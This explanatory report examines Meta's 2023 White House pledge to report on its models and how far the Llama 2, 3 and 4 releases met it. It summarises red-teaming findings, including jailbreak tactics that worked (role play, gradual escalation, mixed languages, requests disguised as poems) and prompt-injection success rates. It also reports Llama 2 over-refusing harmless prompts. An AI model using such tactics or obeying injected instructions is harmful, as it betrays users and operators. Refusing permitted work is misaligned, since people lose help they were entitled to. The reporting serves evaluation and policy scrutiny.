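# Meta's 2023 White House pledge to report what its AI models can and cannot do

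## What Meta promised in July 2023 and how it said Llama 2 complied

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises to the Biden administration about how they would develop artificial intelligence. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes Llama, a family of large language models (systems that learn from enormous amounts of text to write text). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks with each other and with governments, and protect the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of unreleased models. They would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, study AI's risks to society, and apply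 AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Nick Clegg, who attended the White House meeting for Meta, called the commitments an important first step. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, he added that companies developing new models "should be transparent about how their systems work".

The sixth commitment, the reporting pledge, is the easiest for an outsider to check because keeping it means publishing something. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the only one of the eight under which companies promised to make information public, but the first commitment, on attacking one's own models, also promises that companies will disclose their testing and safety procedures in the same reports.

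### The wording of the reporting pledge

The pledge has a headline and three sentences. The first gives the reason for the pledge, that users should understand what a system can and cannot do. In the second, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The third lists what those reports should contain. Together, the headline and third sentence give seven items to report.

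| Reporting item | Source in the pledge |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Headline |
| Limitations | Headline; the third sentence specifies significant performance limits that bear on where the model is suitable |
| Appropriate uses | Headline |
| Inappropriate uses | Headline |
| Safety evaluations | Third sentence, with dangerous capabilities as an example |
| Societal risks | Headline and third sentence, with fairness and bias as examples |
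| Results of adversarial testing | Third sentence, for tests of whether the model is fit to deploy |

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully. Wang and colleagues divided the pledge into the same seven parts when they later scored the signatories.

Companies "commit" to publishing reports, but the wording is weaker on what those reports "should" include. The pledge does not define a "significant" release. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* that the pledge does not specify how often companies must report or in how much detail. The pledge also sets no deadline, so a report published six months after the model's release would satisfy the text as well as one published the same day.

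Companies should report their safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Judging by the first commitment, these capabilities include helping with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, controlling physical systems, and self-copying. An obvious reason for the exception is that a detailed account of how a tester got useful advice about a pathogen would also help someone who wanted to make one. But the company decides what is responsible, and the text does not require it to disclose that it has withheld anything. A reader who finds no results on biological weapons therefore cannot tell whether the company skipped the tests or withheld the results.

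The pledge had no deadline, auditor or penalty. WilmerHale noted that it had no enforcement mechanism, and Wang and colleagues criticised it for not providing a way to monitor what companies did. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, responded to the pledge within days. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he welcomed the promises but wanted mechanisms for companies to prove that they had kept them.

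### Which models it covered, and for how long

The phrase "within scope" matters for Meta because the July text limits commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause's examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, with no Meta model among them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), read the clause as covering only the next generation of models. Fist, at CNAS, read it the same way and added that a model only as capable as GPT-4 would fall outside it.

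The clause does not define what makes one model "overall more powerful" than another, and the word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold is fixed at GPT-4 as it was that month, and any developer that keeps improving its models will eventually exceed it. If it refers to the day a new model comes out, the threshold rises whenever anyone releases a better model, and a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to report.

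In September 2023 eight more companies signed up, including IBM and Nvidia, and the scope clause changed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text from that round, covers models more powerful than the most advanced one made by "the company making the commitment". The wording of the reporting pledge stayed the same. To be covered under the July text, a new Llama model would have to be more powerful than every existing model in the industry, but under the September text it would only have to surpass Meta's own previous best.

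The evidence does not settle whether the September wording bound Meta. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified" the scope, which implies a single text for everybody, and the September version is one of their reasons for scoring each company on its flagship model (the one they judged its most capable or most prominent). However, they mistakenly describe the September version as naming several companies' leading models, when those names are in the July version. The September document has no list of signatories and no statement that it replaces the earlier one. In a submission to the British government the following month, Meta (2023) referred to "frontier AI systems as defined in the White House Commitments" without indicating which definition it meant. Meta certainly accepted the July scope. The September scope is a reasonable standard to hold it to, but Meta may never have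 agreed to it.

The promises have no end date. In the July text, companies "intend" them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The text does not specify whose regulations would count or how close a match "substantially the same" requires.

### What Meta published with Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 (Meta, *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, 2023), three days before the White House announcement. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone who accepts the licence may download, run and alter its trained parameters. Meta offered it in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a pretrained model and as Llama 2-Chat, a version tuned for conversation. With it, Meta published a research paper, a model card, a Responsible Use Guide and an acceptable use policy.

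Most of the reporting is in the paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which covers the model's capabilities thoroughly. It gives scores on a broad set of academic benchmarks, including some on which the model did worse than OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, against 70.0 for GPT-3.5. On the programming test HumanEval, it scored 29.9 per cent against 48.1. The paper also reports a check for benchmark questions that had leaked into the training data, which found signs of inflated scores on two of the benchmarks.

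A model card is a short standard document that gives a model's design, intended uses, test results and limits. The one for Llama 2 takes up about a page in the paper's appendix, and a stand-alone version, Meta's *Model Details*, repeats some of the paper's safety scores. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such releases are, judged that the card gives "the absolute minimum of detail" and nothing on training data. The appendix version does have a few lines on data (2 trillion tokens, or word fragments, from publicly available sources that it does not name). The seven reporting items do not include training data, but they do include suitable and unsuitable uses, and the card covers both. It lists commercial and research use in English as intended, with the chat models meant for assistant-like conversation. Use in other languages is out of scope, as is anything the law or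 Meta's policy forbids.

That policy, Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, is much more specific. Users agree not to use the model for weapons, military purposes, critical infrastructure, unlicensed medical or legal practice, malware, disinformation or spam, among many other things, and they must tell end users about known dangers of their systems. But a company can write a list of prohibitions without testing anything. If "domains of inappropriate use" means tasks that the model does badly, the card's warning about other languages meets the pledge better.

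Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) tells developers who build products on Llama how to choose a use case, fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose), filter its inputs and outputs, and let users report problems. For the capabilities and limitations of Llama 2 itself, Meta refers readers to the paper and the model card. New America, another Washington think tank, objected in its critique *Responsible Use* that Meta was "placing a huge amount of trust on downstream developers".

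The paper describes the model's limitations candidly but in general terms. Touvron and colleagues warn that the chat model's knowledge stops at a certain date, that it invents facts and gives unqualified advice, and that its performance outside English "remains fragile". They attribute the last problem to the training data, which was 89.7 per cent English. They also admit that their safety training sometimes went too far, so that the model refuses harmless requests. It had trouble, for example, with prompts that used words like "bomb" innocently.

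For the main safety evaluation, Meta's testers put roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts (1,351 single questions and 623 longer conversations) to Llama 2-Chat and rival models. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counted as a violation if the majority placed it in the bottom two grades. The 34-billion-parameter chat model and Falcon, a rival open model, both had violation rates of around 4 per cent. The chat models did worst on unqualified advice, partly because they sometimes left out a disclaimer. Touvron and colleagues caution that the content standards behind the ratings were probably biased in favour of their own model, which makes the comparison with rivals less reliable than the absolute figures. On two automatic tests, tuning raised the largest model's share of truthful and informative answers from 50.18 to 64.14 per cent (ChatGPT got 78.46) and cut its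 toxic outputs from 24.60 per cent to 0.01.

These results are mostly for the chat models with their safeguards in place. Meta also released the pretrained models, with a warning that they needed further safety work, and anyone could retrain the chat models to remove the safeguards. Paul Scharre of CNAS observed that an uncensored variant of Llama 2 appeared online within a day. The reporting pledge does not require a company to test a model with its safeguards removed. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, notes that the White House commitments contain no detail on how a company should decide whether to release weights.

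Touvron and colleagues' discussion of societal risks concentrates on bias. They counted pronouns in the training text and found "he" or its other forms in 50.7 per cent of the documents with gendered pronouns, against 28.5 per cent for "she". They also found a Western skew in references to nationality, ethnicity and religion. They measured how positively the models wrote about people of different races, genders, religions, political ideologies and professions, and reported the results for each group. These findings describe the model and its data, whereas the pledge refers to the model's *effects* on societal risks. Touvron and colleagues concede that benchmarks cannot show the model's impact on people, which would require studies of finished products in use.

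More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, took part in adversarial testing of Llama 2 over several months. Touvron and colleagues measured robustness by γ, the average number of successful attacks that one tester could devise in an hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining, so the average time needed to find a prompt that produced a violating answer rose from about half an hour to a little over two hours. The paper gives no γ for the 70-billion-parameter model, the most capable one that Meta released. Meta held back a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, because it lacked time to red-team it sufficiently. That decision is close to what the pledge means by testing a model's fitness for deployment.

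The Llama 2 paper covers dangerous capabilities in one sentence, which reports that testers specifically tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". The paper gives no figures for these tests and does not describe the tasks or explain what "marginal" meant. Its list of the testers' specialisms includes cybersecurity and election fraud, but not biology, chemistry or nuclear physics. Meta could have cited the qualifier about responsible disclosure to explain the brevity. It did not, so there is no way to know whether it was withholding detailed results or had none.

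### The submission to the UK summit

Three months later, Meta had a chance to explain how all this related to its promises. Before its autumn 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Meta among the six companies that published answers.

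In a section of its submission called "Model reporting and information sharing", Meta quoted the second White House commitment, on sharing information about risks among companies and governments. It then went through the Llama 2 launch page, the Responsible Use Guide, the licence and acceptable use policy, the research paper and the model card. Meta said it had produced these to help people "better understand the capabilities and limitations" of the model, which is almost the wording of the sixth commitment. Elsewhere in the submission Meta cited the third and fourth commitments by number, but it never cited the sixth.

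Wang and colleagues rejected this accounting. They gave Meta credit for the documents under public reporting but none under information sharing, for which they required something beyond public disclosure. Their objection is sound, and the Llama 2 documents fit much better under the reporting pledge. If publication alone were enough, the second commitment, on information sharing, would add very little to the sixth, on public reporting. The second also has companies establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Meta was not a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that four of the other signatories launched five days after the White House announcement, and joined only in May 2024. Meta does have a limited defence. The British heading had already combined the two subjects, and companies and governments can read a public paper like anyone else. The Llama 2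 paper also describes tricks that had worked on early versions of the model, such as wrapping a harmful request in a song or a poem, and the second commitment covers attempts to get round safeguards.

Llama 2 is weak evidence that Meta acted on its promise, because the model was already out when the company signed. Meta may have known roughly what the commitments would be, since its submission describes them as "built with input from leading AI companies", but it had been training the model since January and red-teaming it for months. Meta told the British government that it joined because the commitments reflected things it had been building into its products "for years". If so, it was promising to carry on as before. According to FedScoop, however, a White House official had told reporters that in some cases the commitments would change the status quo for the companies. Wang and colleagues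 later recommended that signatories of such promises report after six months on what they had done about each one, largely so that outsiders could see whether anything had changed.

Llama 2 was also, very probably, outside the scope of the pledge. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge "a large gap in performance" between their best model and GPT-4: 68.9 per cent against 86.4 on MMLU, 56.8 against 92.0 on school mathematics problems, and 29.9 against 67.0 on HumanEval. Llama 2 was therefore not more powerful than the industry frontier on any reading of the July text. The September text does not cover it either, if the comparison runs from the date of that text, because Llama 2 was by then the most advanced model Meta had released. Meta therefore published a good deal that the pledge did not require. The September wording would first cover the next Meta model that improved on Llama 2. For the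 July wording to cover that model, it would also have to beat GPT-4.

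## Llama 3 and the first scoring of the pledge, 2024

Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. Llama 3.1 followed in July and added a model with 405 billion parameters. Llama 3.3, a single 70-billion-parameter model, came out in December.

The April models were clearly better than Llama 2, so the September version of the White House commitments would have covered them. The 405-billion-parameter model was the first that could reasonably be said to fall under the stricter July version too. It scored 87.3 per cent on MMLU and 89.0 on HumanEval, higher than the GPT-4 scores in the Llama 2 paper. That put it past the industry frontier of July 2023, but probably not that of July 2024, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher on both tests.

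### What Meta published

The April release came with a model card and an updated Responsible Use Guide, whose advice on filtering now included tools such as Llama Guard, Meta's own classifier for unsafe text. Meta promised a research paper once it had finished training the largest model. It released that paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), with Llama 3.1 in July. The paper runs to more than 90 pages. For three months, people using the April models had little more than the model card to rely on. The pledge allows this delay because it sets no deadline for reporting.

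Llama 3.3 had a model card but no paper of its own. The card lists benchmark scores, eight supported languages, and intended and prohibited uses, and it briefly describes Meta's safety tests. It refers readers to the Llama 3 paper for details of the safety measures.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticised Meta for being vague about Llama 3.1's training data. Meta disclosed only that the data came from "a variety of data sources". In a draft standard, the Open Source Initiative called for enough detail that a skilled person could recreate a substantially equivalent system. The criticism is fair about Llama's openness, but it is not relevant to the reporting pledge.

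### The safety results in the Llama 3 paper

Grattafiori and colleagues reported the violation rate, also used in the Llama 2 paper, alongside a false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. The two need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect violation rate. Meta's testers ran thousands of prompts in all the supported languages, and also tested the model on long documents and while it was using tools such as web search. The paper's charts label the rival systems "Comp. 1", "Comp. 2" and so on, so nobody can check the results against what the rivals published. Adding Llama Guard reduced violations by 65 per cent on average but increased false refusals.

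The cybersecurity results are more specific, and some are unflattering. The 405-billion-parameter model complied with 10.4 per cent of requests to misuse a code interpreter (a tool that lets a model run programs), compared with 3.8 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model is processing, worked against the larger model 21.7 per cent of the time. In a test of phishing messages aimed at particular people, another language model judged 14 per cent of the larger model's attempts successful, compared with 24 per cent for the smaller model. Meta also tested whether each model could carry out a ransomware attack on its own. Both were good at finding open ports and services on the network, but every attempt to break in failed.

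Two further studies tested for "uplift", meaning whether the model makes people better at causing harm than the internet alone does. In the first, 62 Meta volunteers, half experienced in offensive security and half novices, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither group did significantly better with the model. That is useful evidence against a large effect, but groups of 31 are too small to rule out a modest one. Because everyone used the model in the second challenge, the study also can't separate the model's effect from the effects of practice or any difference in difficulty between the challenges.

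The second study concerned chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists then scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of avoiding detection. Grattafiori and colleagues reported no significant uplift from Llama 3, either overall or for either model size or kind of weapon, and concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to the threat.

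The paper describes the study's design well but omits the number of participants and their scores. It mentions a calculation showing that the sample was large enough, but without those numbers a reader cannot tell how big an effect the study could have missed. Even so, this is much better than the one sentence in the Llama 2 paper.

Reporting on bias, however, declined. Meta tested for hate speech among other hazards, but the Llama 3 paper has no bias measurements like those Touvron and colleagues made for Llama 2.

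### What the companies and their critics said after a year

For the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one. Its article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkilä, 2024) drew on replies from Meta and five others; Inflection did not reply. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found evidence of investment in safety research and technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting. Merve Hickok, who lectures at the University of Michigan School of Information, told the magazine that there were "some good practices towards their own products" but that the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights.

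Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* raised more specific complaints with the companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI developers' safety work, told the publication that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability named in the first commitment. It was unclear whether Meta had skipped the test or withheld the results until a spokesperson, responding to the publication, confirmed that the company did not specifically test for this. The spokesperson said Meta did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

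Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained to Transformer that "we don't actually know the results" of red-teaming across the industry. The Llama 3 paper partly addresses this complaint for Meta. It lists tactics that worked for the red team, such as role play, escalating gradually over a conversation and mixing several languages in one prompt, but it does not report how often each worked or how many problems remained at release.

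The companies' own accounts were little help in checking this pledge. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for written statements on their progress, preferably commitment by commitment. Amazon's reply covered red-teaming, security and watermarking but did not mention the reports it had published on its models. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had signed in September 2023, responded to the sixth commitment by citing a general statement of its ethical principles.

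### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues turned excerpts from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, seven of them for the reporting pledge. They scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, model cards, blog posts and usage policies. They then used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed and checked its results themselves. They accepted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A "no" therefore means that they found too little public evidence, and the company may still have acted.

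Two of the researchers independently gave each company a mark on each indicator, 480 marks in all, and the whole team settled disagreements. The criteria developed as they worked, and some are stricter than the pledge. To earn the mark for safety evaluations, for example, a company had to report tests for severe dangers such as weapons or child abuse. Results on toxic language and bias alone were not enough. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia did not earn the mark because they reported no results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

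For indicators that depend on a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship at the end of 2024. Meta's was Llama 3.3, then less than a month old. The table compares Meta's scores with those of three other signatories.

| Reporting item | Meta (Llama 3.3) | Reason for Meta's mark | Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Google (Gemini 1.0) | OpenAI (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
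| Capabilities | Yes | Card gives benchmark results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limitations | Yes | Card reports limitations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appropriate uses | Yes | Card gives intended uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inappropriate uses | Yes | Card lists prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Yes | Card covers cybersecurity, child safety and CBRN tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Societal risks | No | Card does not report on risks such as fairness and bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
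| Results of adversarial testing | No | Card describes methods without results | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **5 of 7 (71%)** | | **7 of 7 (100%)** | **6 of 7 (86%)** | **5 of 7 (71%)** |

Meta scored slightly above the 16-company average of 64 per cent. Amazon, IBM and Nvidia matched Google, while Cohere and Microsoft matched Meta. Across all eight commitments, Meta met 20 of the 30 indicators, or 67 per cent, level with Amazon and behind OpenAI (83 per cent), Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Its lowest score was zero, for protecting model weights.

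### Whether Meta's score was fair

Each of the seven indicators is worth 14 percentage points. One more mark would have put Meta level with Google, and two more would have put it level with Anthropic. The result therefore depends heavily on a few judgements, and the scorers often disagreed at first. Their initial marks matched in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6 per cent, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". But two people who each said yes at random half the time would agree on about half the marks. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, runs from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is roughly (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.51. If the disagreements were spread evenly, the scorers initially differed on one or two of Meta's seven marks.

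The more serious problem is that all seven of Meta's marks are based on the Llama 3.3 model card. The study does not cite the Llama 3 paper, although Wang and colleagues set out to collect technical reports. The paper includes much of the information on adversarial testing that they found missing, such as how often prompt injection succeeded and which tactics got past the model's safeguards. Llama 3.1 would have been a reasonable choice of flagship because it included Meta's largest model. If they had chosen it, Meta should have earned the mark for adversarial testing and scored 86 per cent. It would probably still have lost the mark for societal risks, because the paper has so little on bias.

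It is harder to decide whether the July paper should count for a model released in December. When Wang and colleagues scored other companies, they accepted documents written for other models. They credited Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reporting its limitations and its suitable and unsuitable uses based on the card for the older Claude 3. They gave Google both marks for uses based on documents for Gemma, a separate family of open-weight models. The Llama 3.3 card also refers to the Llama 3 paper and describes the uplift studies as tests of the whole family.

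However, a list of intended uses carries over to a new version more easily than a test result does. Anthropic's mark for adversarial testing came from a document about Claude 3.5 itself. The Llama 3 uplift studies are some evidence about Llama 3.3, because Meta presented the newer model as performing about as well as the 405-billion-parameter one. But resistance to attack depends heavily on the last stages of training, which Meta had redone for Llama 3.3, so a prompt injection rate from July is poor evidence about the December model. Meta also pledged reports on "all new significant model public releases", which suggests fresh results for each one. On that reading, Wang and colleagues were right to withhold the mark from Llama 3.3, though the missing mark is misleading as a verdict on Meta's reporting in 2024 as a whole.

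In Meta's favour, Llama 3.3 may not have been covered by the pledge at all. According to its model card, it beat the 405-billion-parameter model at mathematics and following instructions but did worse on MMLU and HumanEval. It is hard to call it "overall more powerful" than Meta's previous best, as the September text requires, let alone the industry frontier.

Wang and colleagues were right not to give Meta the mark for societal risks, but they explained their scoring inconsistently. The Llama 3.3 card warns that answers may be biased, which is true of any language model, and gives no measurements. Wang and colleagues did not count Meta's tests on CBRN, cybersecurity and child safety as reporting on societal risks. Yet they said they gave OpenAI the mark because its report on o1 assessed CBRN risks and the model's impact on different occupations. OpenAI did deserve the mark, because its report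 also includes tests for bias, but the study does not give that reason.

A yes-or-no mark also hides large differences in quality, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators are "potentially reductive". All 16 companies got the mark for reporting capabilities, including Inflection for some sample prompts and answers and Adobe for a press release. Google got the mark for reporting limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report, while OpenAI did not get it because its account was not comprehensive.

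Meta's mark for safety evaluations shows the same weakness. The Llama 3.3 card describes the uplift studies but leaves out their findings. That was enough to earn the mark because Meta pledged to report "the results" of adversarial testing but only "the safety evaluations conducted". By this standard, the single sentence on weapons in the Llama 2 paper would probably have earned the mark too.

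## Llama 4 and what its model card left out, 2025

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both accept images as well as text, and both are mixtures of experts, meaning that each model has many blocks of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, and each uses 17 billion per token. Meta also announced Behemoth, a much larger model that it had used to help train the other two and was still training.

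Maverick was the best model Meta had released, so the September version of the White House commitments would have covered it. It scored 69.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 43.4 per cent on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 49.0 and 27.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The July version would also cover Maverick if "frontier" in that text means the frontier as of July 2023. However, Maverick did not lead the industry in April 2025. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, even an early version of Behemoth fell behind OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on several benchmarks.

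### What Meta published

Meta published a launch post, a model card, a licence, an acceptable use policy and a developer guide for Llama 4, but no technical paper like the one for Llama 3. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and the European Open Source AI Index found neither a preprint nor a peer-reviewed paper. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) is an independent summary of public material, though its title resembles that of the Llama 3 paper and makes it easy to mistake for Meta's own report. It includes a note that it is not an official Meta publication, and it takes its facts about training and testing largely from the model card and the launch post.

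| Reporting item | What Meta published for Llama 4 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on 14 benchmarks | Reported |
| Limitations | Twelve supported languages, up to five images at a time, knowledge up to August 2024 | Partly reported; mostly limits on supported use |
| Appropriate uses | Commercial and research use, chat, visual reasoning, captioning, producing training data for other models | Reported |
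| Inappropriate uses | Prohibitions in the use policy; other languages and larger sets of images out of scope | Reported |
| Safety evaluations | Descriptions of tests on weapons, child safety and cyberattacks | Described, mostly without results |
| Societal risks | Three "critical risks", with fairness and bias not among them | Partly reported |
| Results of adversarial testing | Descriptions of methods | Not reported |

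Meta reported some unfavorable benchmark scores. Maverick did worse than Llama 3.1 405B on TyDiQA, a test of answering questions in many languages, and Scout did slightly worse at programming than Llama 3.3. But Meta did not report whether test questions had leaked into the training data, although it had reported this for Llama 2.

Limitations are harder to judge. Meta's online documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, adds that the models understand images only in English, which a developer would need to know. Meta published much less about how well Scout handles very long documents. It advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens, although it had trained the model on texts of up to 256,000. In the card's test of long documents, the model translates to and from a rare language with the help of one book, which is far shorter than 10 million tokens. Even there, Scout did slightly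 worse with the whole book than with half of it, in both directions. Maverick did worse only when translating into the rare language. The launch post adds tests of whether Scout can find a single fact in an enormous text, but that is easier than reasoning about all of it.

Meta describes suitable and unsuitable uses of Llama 4 as fully as it did for earlier models. Its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes the use policy binding on anyone who downloads the models. According to the summary in *Llama 4 model card* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, developers may use unsupported languages or more than five images, but they then take responsibility for safety.

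According to a passage of the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, Meta tests its models adversarially through "recurring red teaming exercises" and uses the lessons to improve its benchmarks and training data. The launch post describes a tool called Generative Offensive Agent Testing, which imitates a moderately skilled attacker over a long conversation. Meta did not report how often such attacks succeeded. The Llama 3 paper had at least given the success rate of prompt injection and listed the tactics that worked.

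### The LMArena ranking

LMArena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time. In its launch post, Meta promoted Maverick's ratio of performance to cost "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

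The Maverick that people could download was different from the version Meta had entered on LMArena. On 8 April LMArena said, in a statement reposted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened its policies. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reported that the downloadable version ranked below rivals that were months old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

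A Meta executive denied manipulating the scores. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a spokesperson who said Meta tries out many variants and called this one "a chat-optimised version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". LMArena complained that Meta had interpreted its policy in an unexpected way, but Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* both point out that the rules did not forbid customised models. The problem extended beyond Meta. A research paper, quoted in press coverage circulated by the Nexa Center in Turin, found no guarantee that any model on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

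The episode probably did not break the reporting pledge. The pledge requires reports on public releases, and Meta never released the experimental version. The card gives benchmark scores for the models people could download, so Meta did report the capabilities of what it released. The launch post also used the word "experimental". But the pledge's stated purpose is to help users understand what a system can and cannot do, and a reader of that post would naturally take 1417 as Maverick's score. Willison complained that the ranking became worthless to him once he learned that he could not use the model that had earned it.

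### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored Llama 4

Researchers from several universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard hosted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model used as the base for other products. Each company is scored on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, with one point for each yes. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover the resources that went into the model (such as training data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it after release.

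For that edition the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of them, including Meta, wrote their own answers, and the team looked for the other six companies' answers itself. Two researchers marked each answer independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies then saw their marks and could correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

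Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists all 100 questions with Meta's answers and marks. Meta wrote the answers, and "Not disclosed" was normally its own reply. Its low marks are therefore less likely to be the result of an incomplete search than the low marks it got from Wang and colleagues, who had overlooked the Llama 3 paper.

Meta scored 31 out of 100, with 7 points for resources, 12 for the model and 12 for its use. Most of the questions go well beyond the reporting pledge, which does not cover the size of the training run or the number of monthly users. The table lists the questions closest to the pledge and the number of companies that earned each point.

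| What the index asked for | Meta's mark | Companies with the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities the developer trained for | Yes | 7 |
| Results of capability tests | Yes | 12 |
| Risks the developer considered | Yes | 9 |
| Risk thresholds | Yes | 7 |
| Results of risk evaluations | No | 4 |
| Overlap between training and test data | No | 0 |
| Measured effect of safety measures | No | 3 |
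| Outside parties hired to assess risks | No | 5 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce capability tests | No | 2 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce risk tests | No | 1 |

Meta also answered "Not disclosed" when asked which independent organisations had tested Llama 4 before its release. Stanford CRFM would have awarded the point even if Meta had answered that none had.

Some of these refusals reveal little about Meta in particular, since no company reported the overlap between its training and test data for every benchmark, and the pledge does not cover code or prompts. The results of risk evaluations matter much more, because Meta fell behind its main American rivals on safety. On the 14 questions about capabilities, risks and safeguards, Meta earned three points and Google four, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned eight each. Meta earned two of the four points on capabilities, where the other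 three companies earned one each, but none of the five on safeguards.

Meta tried to raise its score on safeguards by adding details of Llama Guard 4, its latest filter for harmful text and images. Stanford CRFM still withheld the points because the questions concerned safety training within Llama itself, and Llama Guard is a separate model that checks Llama's inputs and outputs. The distinction matters for an open-weight model because anyone running it can leave the filter off.

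### The passage on cyber risk

The model card's account of cyberattacks illustrates what the index accepted and what it did not. Meta first identified the abilities a model would need to automate an attack or make a human attacker faster or more skilled. It then devised challenges to test Llama 4 and "peer models" for those abilities. The challenges covered automating cyberattacks, finding and exploiting security flaws, and automating other harmful tasks. Meta concluded that its models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes".

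Stanford CRFM quotes this passage in full under the question about which risks Meta considered, and the passage helped Meta earn the point. It contains no results and omits how many challenges there were, how many Llama 4 solved, which other models Meta tested and what Meta would have counted as catastrophic. Llama 4 may have failed every challenge, or it may have solved many that Meta judged too minor to matter. The Llama 3 paper reached a similarly reassuring conclusion but gave enough detail about its hacking study for readers to judge the evidence.

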